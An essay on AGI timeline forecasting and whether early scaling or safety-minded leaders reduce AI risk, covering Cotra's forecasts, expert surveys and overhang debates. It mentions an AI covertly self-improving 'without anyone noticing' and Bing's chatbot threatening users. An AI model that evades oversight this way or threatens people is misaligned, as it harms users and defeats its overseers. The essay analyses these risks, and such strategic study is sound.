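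The last step does a lot of the work. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020 and that this would double about every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute required at about the same pace. Suppose a transformative model needed 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration. It would have cost $10 trillion in 2020. By 2040, after eight doublings of each kind, the cost would be

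$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{17}} \times \frac{1}{2^{8} \times 2^{8}} \approx \$150\ \text{million}$$

Cotra used the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues in the second step of her forecast. Based largely on their results, she assumed that the data a model needs grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model 1,000 times larger would need about 250 times as much data. The scaling laws were therefore one input to her forecast, but the steady fall of the loss curve did not determine the date.

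Her median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, so these estimates can't be treated as either a pre-GPT-3 view or a considered response to GPT-3. She warned that they were "very much in flux" and asked people not to spread the main graphs on social media.

One enthusiastic LessWrong reviewer compared Cotra's report to a climate model, and other timeline methods to extrapolating a temperature chart. He thought everyone should start from its framework, because people who disagreed about data or algorithms could put in their own numbers. That flexibility is useful, but it also means the framework alone doesn't resolve much of the disagreement about timelines.

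### Why her median moved ten years

In August 2022, four months before ChatGPT, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to about 2040. Her chance of transformative AI by 2036 went up from 15% to 35%. In a footnote she compared the odds:

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} \approx 3.05$$

Her observations and thinking since 2020 were therefore about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

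Most of this change came from rethinking assumptions rather than from observing AI progress. Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered the bar for what the AI had to do. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine learning work would be enough, because the AI systems doing that work could then develop the remaining capabilities. For example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI made the field ten times faster, building it would take one year.

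Next she decided that such an AI would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and she thought it more likely that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough. Language models get feedback in about a second, while the shortest feedback time she had assumed before averaged 32 seconds, so training such a model would take only about a thirtieth of the compute. The continued success of scaling was a smaller factor. She had already assumed an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would work with enough compute, so two more years without a failure raised her confidence only modestly.

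She also corrected her estimate of the hardware available in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. With the halving times used above, that correction alone means a fixed budget would pay for a training run of a given size about four years sooner, although no new development caused the change.

The Chinchilla result pushed Cotra's forecast later, even though DeepMind had found a way to train models with less compute. Under the new rule, a model 1,000 times larger needs 1,000 times the data, not 250 times. Because Cotra had based the size of her model on the brain, she now needed four times the compute. Some readers objected that a better training method can't delay AGI, since anybody could still use the old one. A forecaster who fixes a target loss and estimates the compute needed to reach it gets an earlier date from the same paper. The readers have the stronger argument if the aim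 is to predict what developers can do, not how closely they will imitate a brain.

A larger error, in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, became clear later. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, found that her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, and that she had more or less predicted the data centre boom. But it found that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she assumed. Over six years, training would become about five times more efficient at her rate, but more than 700 times more efficient at 200% a year. Cotra had said in her report that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part.

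### When did other researchers move?

Most AI researchers don't write on LessWrong. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed authors at leading machine learning conferences four times. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of it:

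| Survey | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey in the summer, two years after GPT-3 came out and before ChatGPT did. The date had moved by only two years in the six years since the first survey. By October 2023 it had moved by another 12. This fits the view that researchers at large changed their minds only after ChatGPT, but GPT-4 also came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and a survey can't separate the effects of the two models.

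The survey's methods may also explain part of the jump. The 2022 survey drew on two conferences, while AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reached 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Analysts fit a curve to the few years and probabilities each person gives, then combine the curves. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) points out that both steps require judgement. Some sources give the 2022 result as 2059, and others, including *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, give it as 2060.

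Wording makes a much bigger difference. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that AI could automate every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence. The two milestones sound almost the same, and the survey team could not fully explain the gap. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less, were probably underrepresented. The change from one survey to the next is therefore more informative than any single date.

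Researchers' forecasts were also too slow for mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Nobody has formally validated the proof, but Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

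The safety community shortened its timelines earlier than researchers in general, but not all at once in 2020. Cotra wrote in 2022 that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong over the previous two years. Her own large revision came near the end of that period. She also acknowledged social pressure, saying she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most people outside her circle would have called them too short. Some of the community's shift may therefore reflect people adjusting to their friends' views.

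### The case that GPT-3 said little about AGI

Many experts thought GPT-3 was no reason to expect AGI soon. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled scoffers who thought it a waste to train such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared scaling up language models to trying to reach the moon by building higher-flying aircraft. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested the model on everyday reasoning and concluded that its grasp of the world was too poor for people to trust what it wrote.

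The complaint about small gains has proved least accurate. Developers kept getting better results from larger training runs, and progress spread to areas where fluent writing doesn't help. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In July 2025 Marcus had called a prediction of rapid progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy".

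Marcus and Davis had a stronger case about reliability. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told an interviewer in April 2026 that AI could solve difficult mathematics and still make basic logical mistakes, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also said that models don't learn continuously from experience. Cotra had made a related point about GPT-3. She argued that a bilingual person who sees two translated sentences grasps the task at once, so a model that does the same has recognised a pattern rather than learned a difficult new skill. In 2022 she still saw no good evidence that language models could learn such skills over a long exchange.

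LeCun's objection is harder to judge, because developers changed their methods as they went. Todd credits recent progress to larger-scale text prediction, but also to reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. Brown and colleagues had expected text prediction alone to run into limits. Someone who said in 2020 that a bigger GPT-3 would not be enough could claim to have been right, but would have been wrong to conclude that AGI was therefore far off. Researchers were still divided in October 2026, when 52% of the 103 polled by Cybernews thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 22% thought it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, and some respondents must have meant very different systems by "AGI".

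### Forecasts in late 2026

The main forecasts of 2026 are decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027.

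| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats a professional in the top tenth across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including a long conversation test and assembling a model car | Median October 2032 |
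| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, with an easier set of tests | Median August 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Different definitions explain some of the spread, but not the largest gap. The AI Futures Project gives its white-collar milestone roughly even odds before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median for a quite similar definition is two decades later. Forecasts that don't define AGI are worse, because nobody can score them. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October without saying what would count as AGI.

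The panel's forecasts look too cautious so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Todd reports that AI had already passed three hours in April. The forecasters underestimated progress on most of the questions he checked, though beating a benchmark forecast doesn't prove that AGI is near.

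The AI Futures Project has both lengthened and shortened its timelines. When its members graded the first year of their scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than in the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI was completing longer programming tasks. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

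The jump came in November, after the testing organisation METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

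Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more and better data. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods also depend on METR's estimate or on what AI companies report about themselves, so agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the AI Futures Project had moved in the right direction but put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%.

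In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that AI does much worse in real work than on tests. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he found that the real tasks AI could complete were far shorter than forecast, and that the gap was growing. He and METR could both be right about what they measured, since his data cover different companies and METR relied on scores from well-specified tests. But automating research also requires messy work, so his evidence is a serious reason to doubt a date as early as 2027.

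### What people do with an early date

GPT-3 may have influenced when AGI arrives through these beliefs as well as through rivals' engineering. Suppose a company could delay a model by six months for safety testing. If its managers think AGI is 30 years away, the delay takes up less than 2% of the remaining time and hardly matters, but if they think AGI is two years away, it takes up a quarter. A manager who fears a rival's AGI more than the company's own will then see a reason to skip the tests, while one who fears losing control of any such system will see a reason to stop all companies, including rivals, from building it.

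Lifland and colleagues called for the industry to pause or slow down. Cotra's response to her 2022 revision was milder. She planned to push harder to recruit people to work on AI safety and policy. Hassabis, who runs one of the laboratories in the race, estimated in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, then shortened that to two or three years in 2026. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his dates are partly advocacy.

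It is uncertain how much GPT-3 sped up the arrival of AGI, and changes in forecasts are a poor measure of it. Cotra's median moved ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022, while Cottier estimated that GPT-3 had sped up language model scaling at DeepMind and Google by about six months. Even his upper figure of 18 months is only 15% of her revision, and much of that revision came from her lowering the bar AI had to meet and correcting a hardware price. Most of the shortening in the first few years therefore came from people revising their estimates, and the change in the actual date was much smaller and less certain.

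## Is it safer to scale early than late?

Some members of the safety community accepted that OpenAI had sped up progress and thought this might be good. They argued that somebody would eventually have built a model like GPT-3, and that it was better to do so while only a modest leap was possible. If developers had waited, computers would have become cheaper and companies richer, and whoever then tried scaling might have gone from a weak AI to a dangerous one in a single step. On this view, scaling early uses up the overhang of available money and computing power, so later progress is gradual and people can see it coming.

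### Unused hardware and unrecognised methods

People use "overhang" for two gaps. One is a hardware overhang, in which developers know a method that would produce much more capable AI, and enough chips and money exist to use it, but nobody has done so yet. In 2020, Andy Jones thought GPT-3 had revealed a hardware overhang. A larger training run helps to close this gap.

In a method overhang, the hardware already exists, but nobody has found the right method or noticed how well a known one works. When somebody does, developers can immediately use that method on chips they bought for something else. Training a bigger model with the old method doesn't close this gap, and buying more chips can make it more dangerous because the new method will have more hardware to run on.

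GPT-3 reduced both kinds of overhang a little, but a policy that reduces one can increase the other, so it matters which kind an argument is about.

### The argument in 2020

Veedrac defended early scaling in the August 2020 discussion of whether OpenAI was increasing the risks from AI. He compared the danger of scaling up known models to uranium that was already lying around, and said OpenAI was refining it "in microgram quantities". He thought the worst outcome was for researchers to solve all the hard problems first and scale last, because the final step to superhuman AI would then take only money. If developers had already scaled as far as they could, further improvements would need research and thought, which would make it easier to see what was coming.

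Veedrac applied this argument only to scale-ups costing much less than tens of billions of dollars. Data centre budgets have since grown far beyond that, so someone can use his argument to defend GPT-3 without defending everything that followed.

SoerenMind, another participant, agreed that OpenAI was speeding up progress but expected this to make later progress smoother, because a developer that spends as much as it can on compute now leaves less room for surprises. adamShimi asked what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI during the speed-up. He pointed out that the smoothing comes only afterwards, so the argument assumes that returns to scale diminish before AGI, and so far they hadn't. SoerenMind granted this but thought OpenAI was unlikely to be the first to build AGI. That answer doesn't help much if GPT-3 also sped up OpenAI's rivals, because one of them could reach AGI during the speed-up.

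### A jump of a thousand times

An example with invented numbers shows how scaling early could help. Suppose the largest training run today uses 1 unit of compute. Models trained with 16 units show alarming faults that people can still contain, and models trained with 256 units can cause a catastrophe. On one path, the largest run grows fourfold every year for five years, reaching 1,024 units. On the other, developers stop scaling for five years while chips accumulate, and then somebody uses all of them at once.

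| Largest run at the end of year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Five-year halt, then a jump | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |

With steady growth, the danger arrives after four years, and for the last two of those years safety researchers have models that show what is going wrong. With the halt, the danger arrives after five years, but researchers have no such models before then because the jump passes both thresholds at once. A careful developer could stop to train a 16-unit model on the way. But because the chips would already be available, a developer that feared its rivals might stop for only a few months.

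Whether the halt is worse depends on how useful those two years are. If a year of work with alarming models is worth *w* times as much as a year without them, steady growth is better when

$$2 + 2w > 5, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w > 1.5$$

Paul Christiano, who commented on drafts of the scaling laws paper, has suggested a much higher value for *w*. In a LessWrong comment, he estimated that most of the safety community's work is worth at most a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. If *w* is 10, steady growth is worth 22 and the halt only 5. But if early work is nearly as good as late work, the halt is better because it gives people an extra year.

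### Would the chips have been there?

The example assumes that chips accumulate for five years while nobody trains large models on them. But companies make AI chips because AI developers buy them, so without that demand there would have been fewer chips to use in a sudden jump.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, says that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. It estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. That figure may be rough, since the essay also says capacity doubles every seven months, which would give only about 170-fold growth by the spring of 2026. On either figure, demand for AI must have paid for most of the growth.

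The next table uses the same invented thresholds but varies how much compute is available when the halt ends. After the halt, the largest run again grows fourfold a year.

| Compute available after the halt | Danger arrives | Years with alarming models | Steady growth is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 units | Year 5 | 0 | *w* is above 1.5 |
| 64 units | Year 6 | 1 | *w* is above 3 |
| 4 units | Year 8 | 2 | Never |

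In the last row, the halt delays everything by four years. Researchers have the same amount of time with the alarming models and four more years to prepare for them, so no value of *w* can make early scaling better. The case for scaling early therefore depends on chips accumulating even when AI developers aren't buying them.

Some of the potential would have accumulated anyway. The same essay points out that chip factories can switch easily to new designs, so a late starter could have redirected factories that were making other chips. Switching them takes longer than plugging in a warehouse of idle processors, and other people would probably notice. Researchers might also have kept improving algorithms with small experiments. One reader of OpenAI's plans suggested that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both points make the upper rows of the table more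 realistic, but neither supports a full 1,000-fold jump.

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the change more gradual because there would be less of a compute overhang. A year later, he was trying to raise money to make many more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that this undermined Altman's case for hurrying. Altman's defenders could reply that new chips create no overhang if developers use them as soon as they arrive. That reply works for a hardware overhang but not for a method overhang, where every additional chip makes the later discovery of a better method more powerful.

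### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

Christiano used the overhang argument to defend his research. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they rate highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to make ChatGPT. Some people in the safety community thought that RLHF had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had brought dangerous AI closer.

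Christiano (2023) replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang. People would have kept underestimating language models, and progress would have been slower at first, then more abrupt once they found out. He thought that slowing down scaling would likewise make it speed up later, from a lower level of spending. He would much rather have transformative AI first appear in a training run that costs $10 billion than in one that costs $1 billion, presumably because a company that succeeds with $1 billion could soon afford a run ten times larger, while very few could follow a $10 billion run with a $100 billion one.

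But Christiano thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of slowing down, not all of it. His stronger defence was that the acceleration had been tiny. In a footnote he guessed, "wildly", that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

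Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit because it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. Apart from Anthropic, where many former OpenAI staff worked, no other capabilities laboratory had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. (It was really two and a half years, which helps his case.)

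Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. It talked directly to ordinary users, anyone could easily try it, and most people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought people would have realised how good the models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. That was three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on his view ChatGPT brought this realisation forward by about that long, and AGI by less.

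He also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. If somebody credits ChatGPT with $10 billion and then does the same for the founding of OpenAI, the invention of the Transformer, Google's decisions and so on, the total will soon be much larger than the amount by which AI investment could have varied. A commenter replied that such credits can legitimately add up to more than the whole. If a company needed both of its founders, each of them was responsible for all of it. Christiano then corrected his own objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not their sizes, so a hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of

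$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100 \text{ billion dollars}$$

A $10 billion effect from one of them is therefore not absurd.

Much of the disagreement disappeared when Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion invested in AI in 2023, an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. Their estimates of how much ChatGPT's release had hastened AGI were then only a few months apart:

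| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes sooner by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Main reason | A small rise in total investment moves the date very little | Money drawn in by ChatGPT aims more directly at AGI, perhaps making it 3–5 times as harmful |
| Other concerns | More people entering the field | A small chance of a much fiercer race, more competitors and weaker regulation |

Christiano attributed the remaining difference to temperament. He tends to think that fundamentals such as better hardware and growing demand determine how a technology develops, while Habryka gives more weight to particular events. Someone who agrees with Christiano will consider nearly any individual act of acceleration unimportant, including publishing the 2020 papers.

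In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was threatening its users, and Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, this was new evidence that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Neither of them knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is weak evidence for either view.

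Both estimates are well below Ben Cottier's six months for GPT-3, though Cottier was measuring the pace of two companies, not the date of AGI. Habryka also guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 affected total investment more than ChatGPT did, but the timing of data centre spending suggests that ChatGPT had the larger effect.

ChatGPT's reception also exposes a weakness in the argument for scaling early. Outsiders had been using GPT-3 for more than two years, yet within weeks of ChatGPT's release, millions of people discovered that language models were far better than they had thought. OpenAI's early scaling had used up some of the hardware overhang, but it hadn't given most people an early and gradual warning, because they hadn't seen or used the earlier models.

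### OpenAI's case for short timelines

By 2023 the argument had become part of OpenAI's public strategy. Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff, meaning that AGI arrives soon but then develops slowly into something far more powerful. Two writers outside OpenAI made the best case they could for this view in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), though they did not fully accept it.

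Those who favored scaling early conceded that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer, but they argued that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 there were only a few leading laboratories, all of them Western and most of them openly concerned about the risks, so an agreement to slow down at the critical time seemed easier than it might be later. They also thought the compute overhang might be small compared with what a future breakthrough in chips or a sudden surge in funding could create. A moratorium on large training runs would build up an overhang while it lasted.

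They also argue that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to something they have seen, and the public can get used to AI and learn to counter its bad effects. One commenter guessed that for every six months a pause gains now, it loses about three months during takeoff. In that case, hurrying is worthwhile only if the later months are at least twice as valuable.

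Another commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter argued that a company can only choose whether to speed up, and asked how acceleration would affect humanity's chance of survival in each of two imagined worlds.

| | With acceleration | Without acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, and AI is hard to align | 0% | 1% |
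| Overhangs matter, and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |
| Average if both worlds are equally likely | 25% | 3% |

Acceleration comes out far ahead, but only because the commenter assumed that it makes survival ten times more likely in the second world, which is what people disagree about.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was more critical. Alexander (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that even a harmless chatbot "burns timeline" because it attracts money and research that bring dangerous AI closer. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, safety researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

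Alexander also thought OpenAI's behaviour didn't fit its argument. A company that wanted people to adapt gradually would release one model, then wait until researchers had learned what they could from it and society had adjusted before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot within about three months, and was already planning to announce GPT-4. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it didn't do all its research in secret and release the results at once.

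Alexander then tried to reconstruct better arguments for moving fast. One is that if researchers leave many easy improvements to AI methods undiscovered, an AI slightly smarter than people might find them itself and become vastly more intelligent on the same computers, without anyone noticing. If people have already found them, the AI will need much more compute to improve that much, and compute is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. Another is that moving faster now might lead to a frightening but limited accident years before AI becomes truly dangerous, leaving governments time to act.

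He doubted that the bargain was worth making. For it to work, losing time now has to provide more time later, that time has to be much more valuable, and companies and governments all have to behave well at the end. The last condition troubled him because companies that are rushing out products would have to become "model citizens" when the stakes and potential profits are highest. If any of them fails to do so, the world will have given up the earlier years for nothing.

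### What did safety researchers gain?

The case for early scaling is strongest where researchers could not have done useful work without larger models. In 2017 Christiano and a colleague tried RLHF on an older type of language model, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue. OpenAI finished its first successful RLHF project on language models in 2019. This suggests that the technique needed better models than those of 2017 but didn't need GPT-3.

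More ambitious methods needed much larger models. Christiano had hoped to test debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges, and methods that break a hard question into parts that people can check. He expected these to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he told Habryka that he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Faster scaling let researchers test these ideas properly sooner. But they could also have waited for larger models and worked on something else in the meantime, which Christiano considered the best argument that his early work had made little difference.

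By 2023, a shortage of models no longer seemed to be the main problem. The safety researchers Alexander had talked to said existing AI already kept them fully occupied, and they would prefer to understand it before the next generation arrived. One of them thought the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Another safety researcher, replying to Alexander, disagreed even with this, because nobody yet understood how AlexNet or AlphaZero worked internally. But understanding an image classifier may reveal little about how a language model deceives people, so the first researcher's account is more plausible.

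Christiano thought that faster progress had probably gone from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, he wrote, the world would probably have been better off, because developers would already have used up the easy gains, further scaling would have been slower and people would have had longer to respond. On that view, the overhang argument can defend building GPT-3 early, but not the rush to build its successors that people had feared it would cause.

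### Does an overhang remain?

There is much less idle hardware than there was in 2020. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that demand for AI computing is now growing faster than supply. Rental prices for four-year-old Nvidia chips had been falling but have recently soared. One analyst expects AI to take most of the world's production of memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Once AI uses most of the factories that could make its chips, it can't keep growing by taking capacity from other products.

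This partly supports Veedrac and SoerenMind, since a company that wants 1,000 times more compute today can't simply buy it. But developers used up the overhang quickly, in many steps so close together that governments and researchers had little time to respond to each one.

Even when chips are scarce, a company could suddenly put much more compute into a single training run. Companies use many of their chips to answer customers' requests and run smaller experiments. A company could pause some of that work to free up chips, though it would lose revenue during the training run.

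It is harder to tell how large the method overhang is. Participants in a 2025 forum discussion disagreed about how much untapped ability existing models had. One argued that developers and safety testers consistently underestimate what better instructions and software can add, so a model that passes its safety tests may be more capable than the testers think. Another thought this gap had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because developers had trained models so heavily to use their abilities. He guessed that spending far more on each answer might give a preview of the models of 6 to 12 months later. A third pointed out that the success of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had shown that even after years of scaling, there was more to gain from further training than people had recognised.

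One forum writer estimated a 10% chance of a larger surprise, in which a new method produces a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research. The writer thought more available compute made such a jump more likely, so the data centres that have used up the hardware overhang may have added to this risk.

AI could also start finding new methods. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* predicts that the effect of the overhang will fade over the next few years, while AI increasingly helps to design chips, produce training data and speed up research. An AI that then found a much better training method could use it on far more hardware than anyone had in 2020. Researchers may have already found some of the easy improvements since then, but nobody knows how many remain.

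## Is it better if safety-minded developers lead?

Someone who rejects the argument for scaling early can still defend OpenAI by arguing that, if AGI is coming anyway, who builds it may matter more than whether it arrives a year or two sooner. On this view, careful people who refuse to scale up their models delay AGI only slightly and leave the lead to someone who worries less about safety.

In August 2020, Veedrac thought it better for OpenAI to get the technology in 2024 than for somebody else, presumably a worse steward, to get it in 2026. He doubted that a few years' delay would help alignment research much. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, and thought this made the company less likely than an ordinary one to misuse the power that would come from building transformative AI first.

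### What the argument has to assume

Suppose that helping a careful developer brings AGI forward by *a* years, and that each lost year lowers humanity's chance of survival by *r* percentage points. The help also raises the probability that a careful developer is in front by *q*. If humanity's chance of survival is *d* points higher with a careful developer in front, helping is worthwhile when

$$q \times d > a \times r$$

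Paul Christiano guessed in 2022 that accelerating AI by a year would lower the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. The table uses one point in some rows and a more pessimistic five in others.

| AGI comes sooner by (*a*) | Loss per year (*r*) | Advantage of a careful leader (*d*) | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 point | 10 points | 5% |
| 6 months | 1 point | 1 point | 50% |
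| 2 years | 1 point | 10 points | 20% |
| 2 years | 5 points | 5 points | 200%, which is impossible |

Veedrac compared a world where OpenAI certainly leads with one where it certainly doesn't, so his *q* is 100%. With a loss of one point per year, OpenAI would only need to be two points safer than the alternative. In practice, nobody who helps a company can be nearly that sure of changing who wins.

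In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin challenges the assumption that developers differ, asking what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have built one. If no developer can make such a system safe, *d* is zero and the argument fails. The argument still holds if a careful developer has even a modestly better chance, but its supporters then have to say what that developer would do differently.

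Most of what a safety-minded developer could do with a lead takes time. Suppose each month of extra safety work before AGI lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and a careful developer has a 50% chance of leading by 12 months. That lead would lower the risk by 6 points, so the expected benefit is 0.5 × 6, or 3 points. Now suppose worried researchers start a second careful company. The chance that one of the two leads might rise to 70%, but with more companies close together, the lead might shrink to four months. The expected benefit would then fall to 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 points, even though a careful developer would be more likely to lead.

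The two companies could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, because they would then only need to stay ahead of careless rivals. One forum member who supported safety work at the laboratories was puzzled that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others with similar worries were racing each other instead of making such a deal.

Believing that safety-minded developers should lead can make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams with more enmity towards their rivals take fewer precautions. A team that thinks everything depends on who wins has high enmity, however much it cares about safety.

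### What people at OpenAI believed

Jacob Hilton's 2022 post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* denied that the company's leaders dismissed existential risk. A reader asked why they then kept building something that might end life on Earth. Christiano replied that many people at OpenAI and elsewhere thought better hardware and outside research largely determined the timeline for AI. By comparison, they thought it very important who builds AI and how.

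According to Christiano, people who held this view tended to worry less about alignment and more about conflict between countries. They also thought alignment researchers could achieve very little so far in advance, which he considered perhaps the most important difference. If early alignment research achieves almost nothing, losing a month of it does almost no harm. Whether acceleration is good then depends on other trends, such as whether institutions are improving and how much to fear China's rise relative to the West.

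Christiano disagreed. He thought OpenAI had meaningfully sped up AI without adequately considering the downsides, although many of its safety-focused staff had objected to particular decisions. In his view, faster progress left less time for the safety community to grow, and that community had been growing regardless of how much interest there was in AI. He suspected that motivated reasoning, or selection within OpenAI and the circles around it, had helped the more optimistic arguments spread.

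But he also thought LessWrong readers greatly overestimated the harm from OpenAI's acceleration, and he doubted that this harm outweighed everything else the company did. He gave little weight to Ben Hoffman's 2017 complaint that OpenAI had spoiled a world in which only DeepMind worked on AGI. He called that situation "relatively flimsy".

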